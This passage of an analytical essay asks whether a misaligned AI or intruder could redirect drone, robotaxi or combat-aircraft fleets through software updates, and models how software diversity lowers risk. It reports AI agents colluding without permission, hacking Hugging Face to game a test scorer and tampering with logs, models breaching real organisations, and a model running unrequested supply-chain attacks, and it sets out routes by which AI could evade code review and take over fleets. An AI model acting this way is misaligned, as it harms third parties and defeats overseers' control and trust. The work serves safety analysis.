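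Shakirov describes a smaller attack, on COS Project, another group of Russian volunteers, which makes firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Attackers apparently flooded its servers with traffic, and users could not update their controllers. A second Ukrainian group, the IT Army of Ukraine, also took credit.

If GUR is right, the drones' software needed a server's permission to work normally, so an outage could affect drones already in the field, whereas Shakirov's account implies that the outage only delayed updates. GUR had an interest in making the damage sound large, and its "probably" suggests it was guessing at the effect on pilots. Drones with "1001" seem to fly without the server, since the developers told the service centres to disconnect their terminals but in neither account of the attack told anyone to stop flying.

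Both attacks interrupted a service. Nobody has shown that either one redirected a drone.

### Jamming and the time left for testing

Drone pilots depend on radio for control and often on satellites for navigation. An enemy can jam the radio link and fake the satellite signals. When one side changes its jamming, the other may need new software to use different frequencies, ignore false positions or fly without GPS. Armies keep some of their signals secret until a war starts, so the other side often can't test its software against them in advance and has to update it after the first losses.

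The "1001" firmware had reached version 53 about two years after its launch, or roughly one version every two weeks. Some releases added support for more DJI models, so not all of them were responses to jamming. Still, Waymo took longer than two weeks to finish fixing its school-bus fault after finding the cause.

A two-week update cycle leaves little time to find rare faults. Suppose a new version causes a crash on one flight in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, testers need about 3,000 flights (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A team that manages 200 flights a day needs 15 days. With only one day of testing, it has an 18% chance of seeing the fault.

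But the army also loses drones while it tests an update. Suppose it flies 500 drones a day and the new jamming brings down 30% of those with the old software. It would lose 2,250 drones during fifteen days of testing, while the undiscovered fault would bring down about one drone every two days. Releasing the update after one day of tests is clearly better, provided that the fault affects each drone independently. But the same short test would also miss a fault that grounds every drone on a particular date, or dormant malicious code that someone hid in the update, and either could disable the whole fleet.

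Software also fails in less hurried trials. In July 2025 an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat, built by a rival company, ran into it and flew over its deck, Reuters reported. Two months earlier, more than a dozen drone boats had failed in a single Navy exercise, according to *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. So many failures in one exercise suggest a common cause, but the number alone doesn't prove it.

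### Moves towards common software

The drone software company Auterion has a guidance system for 50,000 Shrikes, small attack drones made in Ukraine. Such software can steer a drone towards its target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. If all 50,000 ran the same version, whatever fooled one, such as an unusual camouflage pattern, would probably fool the others. The enemy would have many chances to find such a weakness, because some drones crash without exploding and can be taken apart. However, one-way drones are used up as they arrive, so the 50,000 would never all be in service at once.

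In the United States, the common software is in the defences against drones. Radars, cameras, jammers and interceptors from many companies have to work together but often fail to, so a US government task force, JIATF-401, chose one command system, Lattice, from the defence company Anduril. *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses* (Scher, 2026), written for the task force, calls the agreement "a common technological backbone" for the military and other federal agencies. The agreement allows for purchases of up to $20 billion, and the first order was worth $87 million, according to Anduril's announcement in COTS Journal, *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. The Army had already chosen Lattice as its fire control platform against drones, according to ASDNews' *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle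 Command System Maneuver Program* (2025).

At least 20 vendors took part in a counter-drone exercise at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2026, and all had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice (Vincent, 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*).

The vendors' radars and interceptors keep their own firmware, so a fault in one company's radar stays in that radar, but they share a picture of the sky. If an update made Lattice mistake a type of friendly drone for a hostile one, weapons from all these companies could receive the same wrong target. An intruder might cause this error deliberately, and armies do attack each other's command systems. Ukrainian officials say that Russian hackers tried in 2022 to steal information from Delta, the platform Ukraine uses to combine data from drones, satellites and cameras.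 Ukraine stopped that attempt, but The Record reports that attacks on Delta continue.

Robert Fletcher, who leads a sensor team at Yuma, told Vincent that customers usually have their own version of Lattice, which suggests separate installations rather than one central server. An intruder would then have to break into each installation separately, but all of them would still depend on Anduril for new software.

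### Drone wingmen with interchangeable software

The US Air Force is trying to avoid such dependence on one company as it buys Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded the first production contracts to General Atomics, for the FQ-42A, and Anduril, for the FQ-44A, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It expects to have more than 150 by the end of the decade and wants about 1,000 in the long run. It also plans to field 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

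The Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that carries out their missions separately. It chose six companies that may compete for the software work over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are now competing against each other in the first of two six-month rounds.

All six must use the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns. It separates an aircraft's flight software from its mission software. The flight software keeps the aircraft flying safely and stays with the airframe. The mission software determines how to carry out the pilot's orders, and any vendor can supply it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains that because A-GRA standardises the connection between the two, a company can update its mission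 software without changing the flight software.

The February tests support this. Collins' software flew the General Atomics jet, and Shield AI's software flew Anduril's jet. During one flight, Anduril's jet switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own. A second program on board could be a useful fallback if an update breaks the first, as long as the fault doesn't also affect the ability to switch between them.

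According to the US Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the government owns the architecture used in both prototypes, and the software came from Collins and Shield AI. Military Times writes that the Air Force put "government-owned autonomous software" into both, which would mean that they had mission software in common, but this seems to be a misunderstanding. Two companies can follow the same interface standard without sharing any code, much as two web browsers can open the same page. However, an error in the standard would affect both. For example, if it left the unit of altitude unclear, every vendor might have to guess, and some would guess wrong.

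The competition may still leave both kinds of jet running mostly the same mission software. The US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says the service plans to name one primary supplier of that software for this first group of aircraft by summer 2027. Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones in the coming months* reports that Timothy Helfrich, the general in charge of buying the aircraft, said on 28 September 2026 that the choice was getting close. With three suppliers, the Air Force would have to test six combinations of aircraft and software before every release.

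The Air Force could still add variety, as it can license software from any of the six companies at any time during the six years. Helfrich has also talked of keeping several vendors, perhaps even into large-scale production. Competition between suppliers lowers the price and prevents dependence on one company, even if only one program flies at a time. But protection against a common failure requires different programs flying on the same day, which the Air Force's announcements do not promise.

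Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* lists the ability to send new behaviours to "the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously" as one of the architecture's advantages. This would clearly help a commander facing a new kind of jamming, but it would also deliver a faulty update to every aircraft at once.

### What is public about military updates

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) is the transcript of a February 2026 panel where three Air Force officers described the plans for updating the wingmen. Matthew Jensen commands the unit that works out how to use the aircraft, and his staff talk to the software companies almost every day. He would like to fly, report problems, and have new software on the aircraft the next morning, but said this might be "a little ways off".

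Helfrich said that the first version in service will be basic and that the companies will keep improving it. They have a financial reason to respond quickly, because the Air Force pays the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. Whether they have an equally strong reason to test thoroughly depends on how the Air Force judges an update that pilots like but that has a rare, hidden fault.

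Separating flight software from mission software makes quick updates less dangerous. If a mission update is bad, the flight software should still keep the aircraft in the air. But, like a robot arm's control software, it doesn't check whether the task makes sense, so the aircraft can fly normally towards the wrong target.

Finding out why the software did something is also slow. Jensen said that after early demonstrations, engineers searched through the code while the pilots waited to discuss the flight. He hopes a language model will eventually explain the software's decisions. That would save time, but an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, so the engineers would need some way to check it.

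The officers did not say who signs new software, how much testing it needs before a combat flight, whether it goes to a few aircraft first, or how a squadron would return to the old version. The Air Force's announcements don't include this information either. The Air Force has good reason to keep some of it secret, since an enemy could use it. But outsiders therefore know less about how the Air Force updates a combat jet than about how Waymo fixed its cars' response to school buses, which Waymo had to explain in a public recall filing. The Air Force has published the A-GRA standard itself, though.

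### What makes military drones hard to redirect

Most drones in Ukraine carry explosives, but they are harder to redirect in large numbers than a fleet of robotaxis because many attack drones fly only once. If an army launches 1,000 a day and each flies for 15 minutes, an intruder who could send a command to every drone in the air would redirect only about ten on average. Dormant malicious code could redirect more, because it could act in each new drone after take-off. If the army took two hours to notice and stop launching, it would lose control of about 83. Cruise missiles fly much farther than small drones, but they are also one-way weapons that have to be launched before an intruder could redirect them. The US Air Force plans to buy nearly 28,000 cheap ones over five years, DefenseScoop reports.

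Reusable drones can be redirected more than once. In November 2026 the Pentagon tested reusable bomber drones from eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. Drones from different suppliers may still share a fault. One of the eight, Swarm Defense, built its prototype in two and a half weeks, and a company working that fast will probably rely on ready-made flight controllers and software, which its competitors may use too.

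Crews also have to load most of these drones. An unarmed bomber drone can do little more than fly into something, and a small drone needs a charged battery even for that. A takeover would therefore have to happen after crews had armed the drones. A large share of the fleet might be armed during an offensive, but very few drones would be armed on a quiet day.

Small battery-powered drones also can't fly far, so a redirected one can threaten only what is close to it. At the front, that includes the soldiers who launched it, but not distant cities.

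The last limit is that some drones fly without a radio link. Some trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which makes them immune to radio jamming and gives an intruder no radio link to break into. Russia did not have enough of these in September 2025, according to a Russian military blogger cited by the Institute for the Study of War. Other drones fly the last part of their route on their own. An outsider can't send new orders to either kind, but malicious code that arrived with the last software update needs no orders. Malware has similarly reached military networks that had no internet connection. The owner also can't recall a drone without a link when something goes wrong.

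Drone wingmen have few of these limits. They are large jets that return to base, and they have a data link so that pilots of crewed fighters can direct them in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave an Anduril jet broad instructions and left its software to work out the manoeuvres. Unlike the Yarbo mowers, the wingmen already carry software that turns a short order into a mission, so an intruder who could send orders the aircraft accept would not need an operator for each one.

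More people will have access to one of these aircraft than to an ordinary fighter. Jensen expects that dozens of people may deal with a single aircraft in a day, as one pilot hands it over to another. At each handover, the aircraft must accept orders from the new pilot and reject everyone else, including an enemy who has captured a genuine control tablet. Ground crews will still have to load the missiles, so a redirected jet would be unarmed unless they were already preparing it for a mission.

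## Could a misaligned AI system redirect a fleet through its updates?

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Nobody has reported such a system trying to take over a fleet, so any answer has to rely on what an attack would require, arguments that several writers have made since 2019, and what AI agents did to other people's computers in 2026.

A vendor may give an AI system access that a human intruder would have to steal, and the system can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow. Makris could steer only one mower at a time because somebody had to watch through its camera. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a kind of AI system that has no body but can control existing robots through a computer. He expects that the computers used to train it could run millions of copies,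 each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though the physical world might slow them down. With that many copies, a separate one could steer each of Yarbo's 11,000 mowers.

### Three routes and their conditions

An AI system could write or review an update, break into the service that delivers it, or be the model that the update installs. In each case, it needs access to the software, and its change must pass the vendor's review and reach enough machines to matter. The machines must then serve the system's aim and keep doing so after their owners react.

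| Condition | Writing or reviewing the update | Breaking into the update service | Being the model on the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The vendor grants it | The system must get past the vendor's security | The vendor installs the model itself |
| Passing review | Harmful code must look ordinary to reviewers and behave well in tests | The system needs signing keys, or must slip in a file before the vendor signs it | The unwanted aim must stay hidden in tests and survive later training |
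| Reaching enough machines | A normal release delivers the change | The change must spread before the vendor notices the break-in | Every machine with that model has the aim |
| Doing something useful | The update must contain a plan, or open a way to send orders later | The same, although control of the backend also allows direct orders | The model must be able to plan, and its copies must act together |
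| Outlasting the response | The system must keep control while people look for the fault, but may be asked to write the repair | The vendor can shut down its servers and replace the keys | Owners must switch off or replace the model while it controls the machines |

All five conditions have to hold, so success is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, an attempt would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Twenty independent attempts would give a 47% chance of at least one success. But vendors would probably tighten their security after the first failure, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed. An AI system that foresaw this would have a reason to wait for one good opportunity.

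Multiplying the chances of each condition can also make an attack look harder than it is, because one cause can satisfy several conditions. An AI system that writes a vendor's code, reviews it and runs the company's security has already met the first two, and it is well placed to interfere with the response.

### Writing or reviewing the update

A vendor that lets an AI system write its code gives the system the kind of access that the SolarWinds intruders had to break in to get. The vendor then signs the code. Review and testing are the main obstacles to a misaligned system that tries to hide malicious code, as they were for Jia Tan, who put a backdoor in the xz library.

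*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, describes how such oversight might fail. A fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI system called Agent-4 for its research and cybersecurity. Copies of the older Agent-3 read every line of code and report suspicious activity to people, but Agent-4 is much more capable than its monitors.

In this story, monitoring still catches Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that random noise makes copies of Agent-4 do better on some AI safety tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal signals also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

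Adding reviewers helps only if they would miss different things. Three independent reviewers who each overlook one harmful change in ten would all overlook the same change one time in a thousand. If all three are copies of the model that wrote the change and share its aim, they may approve it every time. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai make the same point about AI safety methods in general, arguing that layered protection depends on the layers not failing together.

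AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more pessimistic about automated review in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that anything meant to suppress influence-seeking AI systems must know something they don't. Once the systems can outthink it, they can avoid it or even take it over. If the reviewers are also AI systems, they may start seeking influence themselves.

To redirect a fleet, a change that passes review must also alter the software that chooses routes or targets, or provide a way to send orders later. Harmful brake firmware could make cars crash, but it couldn't give them a new task, because a brake unit doesn't have the car's location. An AI system that works for the vendor can prepare with the vendor's source code and simulators, which an outsider usually lacks.

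A vendor that finds a fault may also ask the AI system to repair it, and the system can then put the next harmful change into the repair. Even with engineers who wanted to fix the fault, Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to get the school-bus repair onto all its cars. A vendor could protect itself by keeping staff who can maintain an older version without the AI system's help, although this would get harder with every release.

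### Breaking into the update service

To redirect a fleet through its updates, an AI system would have to do what a human hacker would do. DoFun's update service carried malware into cars for about 19 months, so it doesn't take a brilliant attacker to exploit a careless vendor. Uptane with offline image keys is much harder to abuse, because an intruder on the director's server can't install new software on units that use full verification. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what AI agents can do against real companies.

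In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face. Developers use this website to share AI models and data, including open robot models such as OpenVLA. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

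noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that investigators found about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then worked for days on tricking the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

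The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. But one agent decided that another's uploads were malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong copy of the report.

OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Investigators could not assume the agents' records were genuine, as noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. They also depended on OpenAI for access, on terms that a LessWrong commenter called extremely restrictive, though they say OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

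On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious package for PyPI, a public library of Python software, that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Like the SolarWinds attack, the package reached its victims as software they downloaded from an outside source, but on a far smaller scale. The models may have mistaken the real organisations for part of the exercise, in which case the incident is better evidence of careless testing than of unintended aims.

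The third piece of evidence is a September report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches the victim through software it gets from others. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets lay outside Astra's assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

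At Astra's rate, a batch of ten independent runs would include at least one completed attack about 97% of the time. But the whole test was simulated, and customers get the model with its safeguards on, so the figure doesn't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

The published accounts of these cases mention no vehicle, robot or weapon. The agents attacked a website, the computers of three organisations and a simulated network. These attacks showed that agents can get into some real companies and can use shared software to reach machines they haven't attacked directly. Attacking a well-run fleet would also require the vendor's signing keys or a way into its release process, and none of the agents is known to have obtained either.

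Their conduct is also worrying. Astra went beyond its task in the simulation, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated without permission and tried to cover their tracks. But the agents in that attack wanted information about a test, and a fleet of cars would be of no obvious use for that.

### Being the model on the machines

If the misaligned system is the robots' own AI model, the vendor itself installs it on every machine. Current robot models are poorly suited to a takeover, because they only predict the next movement and often get it wrong. A takeover would need a model that understands its situation well enough to behave normally until the right moment. Companies have reason to build models closer to this, because a robot that can plan its own work is worth more to customers. They could also run the planning model in the backend and have it direct the whole fleet.

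The copies would have to act at about the same time. The agents in the OpenAI test had a message board, but machines may not need one if they all react to the same event. Christiano's essay explains why such an event might set off many AI systems together. Training rewards good performance, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to gain more of it, so it is hard to distinguish during training from a system that simply does its job.

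Misaligned AI systems would gain most by staying useful until people could no longer recover from a large failure of their automated systems. Their incentives would then change. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail and the disturbance spreads to others. He calls this a "correlated automation failure". The systems would not need to coordinate, just as the robotaxis in San Francisco stopped without coordinating when the traffic lights went dark.

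Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The leaders then try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. An army that runs one model on all its machines would be especially exposed.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the most influential AI systems would also lose the most in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He noted that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Another commenter replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without much coordination. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for AI systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for those as powerful as countries. The objection seems weaker for a fleet of identical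 robots, because copies of one model probably share an aim and have little reason to police each other.

A person could also plant the aim deliberately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an army or a government but acts for one person or a small group when it matters. A senior insider could give such a system access and weaken the review meant to catch it. The system would be misaligned from the point of view of everyone except those it secretly served.

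The two dangers may combine. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI must trust it to seize power and can't easily have people control it at the same time. That would give a misaligned system a good chance to keep the power for itself.

### Where the takeover arguments disagree

Writers who take an AI takeover seriously disagree about how much it would depend on robots. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems about as capable as people could defeat humanity if they worked together. His answer rests mainly on how many copies could run. He supposes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computation used for training would then be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million copies for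 a year each.

Karnofsky expects people to give AI systems control of many cars and robots, and perhaps of military drones and aircraft, because doing so is profitable. Misaligned systems would mostly behave while their numbers grew, much as rebels avoid attacking a government when they have no chance of winning. They would also need servers that people couldn't shut down. With those, they could work with people, some of whom wouldn't know the purpose, to manufacture robots with back doors. Because the back doors would be built in at the factory, the systems could control the robots without a malicious update.

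In *AI 2027* the robots matter more, but the AI system doesn't have to steal them. At the end of 2027, OpenBrain's new system, Agent-5, thinks it could perhaps stage a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug". It spends the following year persuading the US military to take people out of decisions, and helps build factories that make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. According to the scenario's short version, it waits until there are enough robots before it attacks. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors.

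The scenario does contain one very large software update. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival AI systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, under international monitoring. The two old systems have secretly designed it to serve their own interests. Inspectors can confirm that the chips run the agreed model, much as a signature confirms that a file is authentic, but they can't determine from this what the model will do. After the replacement, no rival system remains to oppose Consensus-1.

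In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the attack would work so easily. He says the scenario gives the leading AI vast powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. A defence could hold if local authorities ran physical security, if the AI could not hack every country's or city's defences at once, and if it did not control what people read and believe. He warns against governments that "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the US data and defence company.

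Buterin also expects software security to favour defenders in the long run, because developers could use the same bug-finding AI as attackers and fix the flaws before release. He accepts that attackers could find many bugs if defenders lacked such a tool. He also expects some errors to remain where it is hard to work out what people want from the software. His argument therefore applies better to break-ins than to an AI system that deliberately puts harmful code in its vendor's software.

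Buterin thinks a defence doesn't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position. For this reason he worries about a single dominant AI, even a well-meaning one, and about centralised defences that a powerful AI could turn against the people they protect.

The replies are in Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and the discussion below it. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, asks who would build the defences if all the most capable AI systems were misaligned. Those systems could fund many protective projects and leave out the few that would stop them. Tom Davidson, who has written on secret loyalties, suggests that the company could ask human experts for their own list of projects and treat gaps in the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the gaps meant.

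They also disagree about how much a six-month lead matters. Kokotajlo thinks that a friendly AI system six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Davidson thinks six months matters less, because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. If Davidson is right, an AI that wants a robot army would have to pretend to be aligned for years, and people might find it out in that time. Existing fleets would then be more attractive to it, since a software update can change millions of machines without building anything.

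Lukas Finnveden, who has also written about secret loyalties, expects several misaligned superintelligences to join forces against humanity and share the gains. One commenter thinks one of them might instead make a deal with people against the others, but another replies that people couldn't enforce it. Buterin and Kokotajlo are closer on other points. Kokotajlo agrees that slower AI progress would leave more time to prepare, and admits that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the story.

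### Small fleets that need people

Fleets are still small compared with the populations around them. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, and the US Air Force expects a little over 150 drone wingmen by the end of the decade. Redirected robotaxis could kill many people in a city but couldn't govern it. Tesla's millions of cars could do more damage, but most don't drive themselves unsupervised, and cars can't hold a building or guard a prisoner.

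This objection will weaken if fleets grow as their owners hope. In the *AI 2027* scenario, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028. If it then doubled every year, the world would have about 32 million new robots by mid-2030, roughly one for every 260 people. Factories would have to be built very quickly for this to happen, and Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists building times and regulation among sceptics' reasons for expecting automation to take longer. Waymo's planned growth would bring its fleet to only 20,000 cars.

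Machines also need people to charge, arm and repair them. A stolen robotaxi stops when its battery is empty, a factory arm is bolted to the floor, and most military drones are unarmed until a crew loads them. An AI system that took over a fleet without the cooperation of its staff would therefore lose the use of most of it within hours or days.

The AI might not need longer than that if the fleet only had to support a coup or block the roads during another attack. Karnofsky thinks AI systems could also recruit people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, so some of the staff might keep working. Companies also need fewer people as they automate their depots and repair shops. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Christiano imagines a later stage in which people delegate work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, AIs that don't want the change reversed would be doing nearly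 all the work, and people would have no other workforce to turn to.

Another objection is that a system capable of all this wouldn't need the robots. It could use a biological weapon, as in *AI 2027*, or gain power through money and persuasion. Christiano partly agrees. The researcher Carl Shulman thought the essay made readers overlook robot armies. Christiano told him that control would probably be lost before any such army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail. Shulman replied that the AI systems end up controlling the means of force either way.

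Both can be right, since an AI system could gain power without robots and still need them to keep it. Someone or something has to run the power stations and replace broken servers. An AI that had killed its human workers, or could not persuade or force them to continue, would eventually need robots to do this work.

An AI system could also do serious harm without wanting to take over anything. The agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers to learn how a test was scored. If a system directing a city's robotaxis pursued an equally minor aim at the passengers' expense, the fleet's small size would not protect them.

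## When does dividing a fleet among different software lower the risk?

The obvious way to avoid relying on a single software stack is to divide the fleet among several stacks written by different teams. Whether this lowers the risk depends mainly on how many machines must fail together to cause serious harm.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 machines, and each software stack has a 1% chance per year of being breached by an intruder, who then controls every machine that runs it. Both numbers are invented. If all the machines run one stack, the owner has a 1% chance of losing control of all 10,000 in a year and a 99% chance of losing none.

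Dividing the fleet equally among four stacks puts 2,500 machines on each. If we assume for now that the stacks fail independently, the chance that all four get through the year safely is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, which leaves a 3.9% chance of losing at least one. The chance of losing at least two is about 0.06%, and the chance of losing all four is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

Dividing the fleet replaces a rare, total loss with smaller losses that happen more often, but the average loss stays the same. With one stack it is 1% of 10,000, or 100 machines a year. With four it is 4 × 1% × 2,500, which is also 100.

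### How many machines have to fail

If an intruder needs half the fleet to do serious harm, dividing the fleet among four software stacks lowers the risk from 1% to 0.06%. If a quarter of the fleet is enough, the intruder needs to compromise only one of the four stacks, so division raises the risk from 1% to 3.9%.

Harm may also grow gradually with the number of machines, without a sharp threshold. Dividing the fleet four ways then lowers the average damage if a quarter of the fleet does less than a quarter of the damage. If damage grows with the square of the number of machines, for example, each loss does a sixteenth of the damage but losses happen four times as often, so the average damage falls to a quarter. But if 2,500 machines can do 80% of the damage that 10,000 can, the average damage more than triples.

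The shares also have to be reasonably equal. If 7,000 machines run one stack and three other stacks have 1,000 each, an attacker who takes the large stack has more than half the fleet, and the other three together are not enough. The three extra stacks therefore don't lower the risk, which is 1% again.

Ethereum, the blockchain network that Buterin co-founded, has such thresholds for its own software. The computers that run the network use programs called clients, which separate teams write to a common specification. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Finalized no. 33* (2022), a faulty client can stop the network from making transactions final only if more than a third of the network runs it. If more than half runs it, the client can dominate the choice of which version of the record the network follows, and if more than two thirds runs it, the client can make a wrong version final.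 At the time, more than two thirds of the network still ran a client called Prysm.

By October 2025 the most common client of this kind, Lighthouse, had a share of about 43% and Prysm had 31%, according to *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website. No single client could make a wrong record final any more, but a bug in Lighthouse could still stop the network from making any record final. Four clients with a quarter each would remove that risk too, as long as they didn't fail together.

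Ethereum also had to give people a reason to choose the less common software. In the fleet example, each machine has a 1% chance of being taken over by an intruder however the owner divides the fleet, so someone who owns only one machine gains nothing from division. *Run the majority client at your own peril* (Feist, 2022) explains that Ethereum imposes higher penalties when many participants fail together. A bug in a rare client therefore costs its users a moderate amount, while a bug in the majority client can cost them their whole stake. A robot company can divide its own fleet without such a scheme, but it needs a reason to pay for the extra software stacks when much of the benefit goes to the public.

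### What all the stacks share

Four stacks from different teams may still rely on the same signing service, backend or encryption library. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of each stack's 1% come from something all four share, so that one break-in there takes the whole fleet. The remaining 0.8 points are independent. The chance of losing everything is then

P(all *n* stacks) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ,

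where *p* is one stack's yearly chance of being lost, here 0.01, and β is again the share that comes from the common cause, here 0.2. With four stacks the second term is about four in a billion, so practically the whole risk is the first term, 0.2%. It would still be 0.2% with forty stacks.

The formula comes from the beta-factor model, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for safety systems with backups, such as those in nuclear power plants. If a plant has ten pumps that each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ cases. If one failure in a hundred has a common cause that disables every pump, they fail together about once in 10,000 cases, so ignoring common causes would understate the risk by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

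Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis*, adapted the beta factor method to software in digital control systems. Several components can fail together only if they share a cause and a coupling mechanism exposes all of them to it. Shared design, installation or maintenance can be such a mechanism. Four robot software stacks with no code in common are still coupled if one team installs them all through one update channel.

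The common cause changes the result most where division seemed to help most.

| Harm requires losing at least | One stack | Four independent stacks | Four stacks with a common cause (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the fleet | 1% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Half | 1% | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Three quarters | 1% | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| The whole fleet | 1% | 0.000001% | 0.2% |

If harm requires half the fleet to be affected, division now cuts the risk about fourfold instead of seventeenfold. Adding more stacks could lower the risk from 0.24% to 0.2% at best. Halving the shared part would lower it to about 0.15% with the same four stacks, so after the first few stacks, separating the signing keys and servers lowers the risk more than adding another stack. The size of β for real software has to be estimated from evidence, because programmers who work separately often make the same mistakes.

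### An attacker who can choose

The calculation so far treats break-ins as chance events, like pump failures, but a human attacker or a misaligned AI system can choose where to attack. Suppose a serious attempt has a 0.5% chance of success against two of the four stacks, 1% against the third and 2% against the weakest, so the average is still 1%. An attacker who can make only one attempt and needs only a quarter of the fleet will choose the weakest stack and succeed 2% of the time, twice as often as against a single stack of average security.

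If the attacker needs half the fleet, the two weakest stacks are the best targets. The chance of breaking into both is 2% × 1%, or 0.02%, which is 50 times lower than 1%. Dividing the fleet can therefore greatly reduce the risk from an attacker who chooses which stacks to target, but only if the attacker needs more than one stack.

An attacker can also break into one stack, hide there and work on the next, whereas two accidents have to coincide to take out half the fleet. If break-ins go unnoticed for five years, each of the four stacks has a 4.9% chance of being broken into during that time, and the chance that at least two are is about 1.3%. A fleet with one stack would have a 4.9% chance of total loss over the same period, so division cuts the risk of losing at least half the fleet less than fourfold, even if the break-ins have no common cause. Five years is a long time, but the malware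 in DoFun's car units seems to have run for about 19 months. Division lowers the risk more when vendors discover break-ins sooner.

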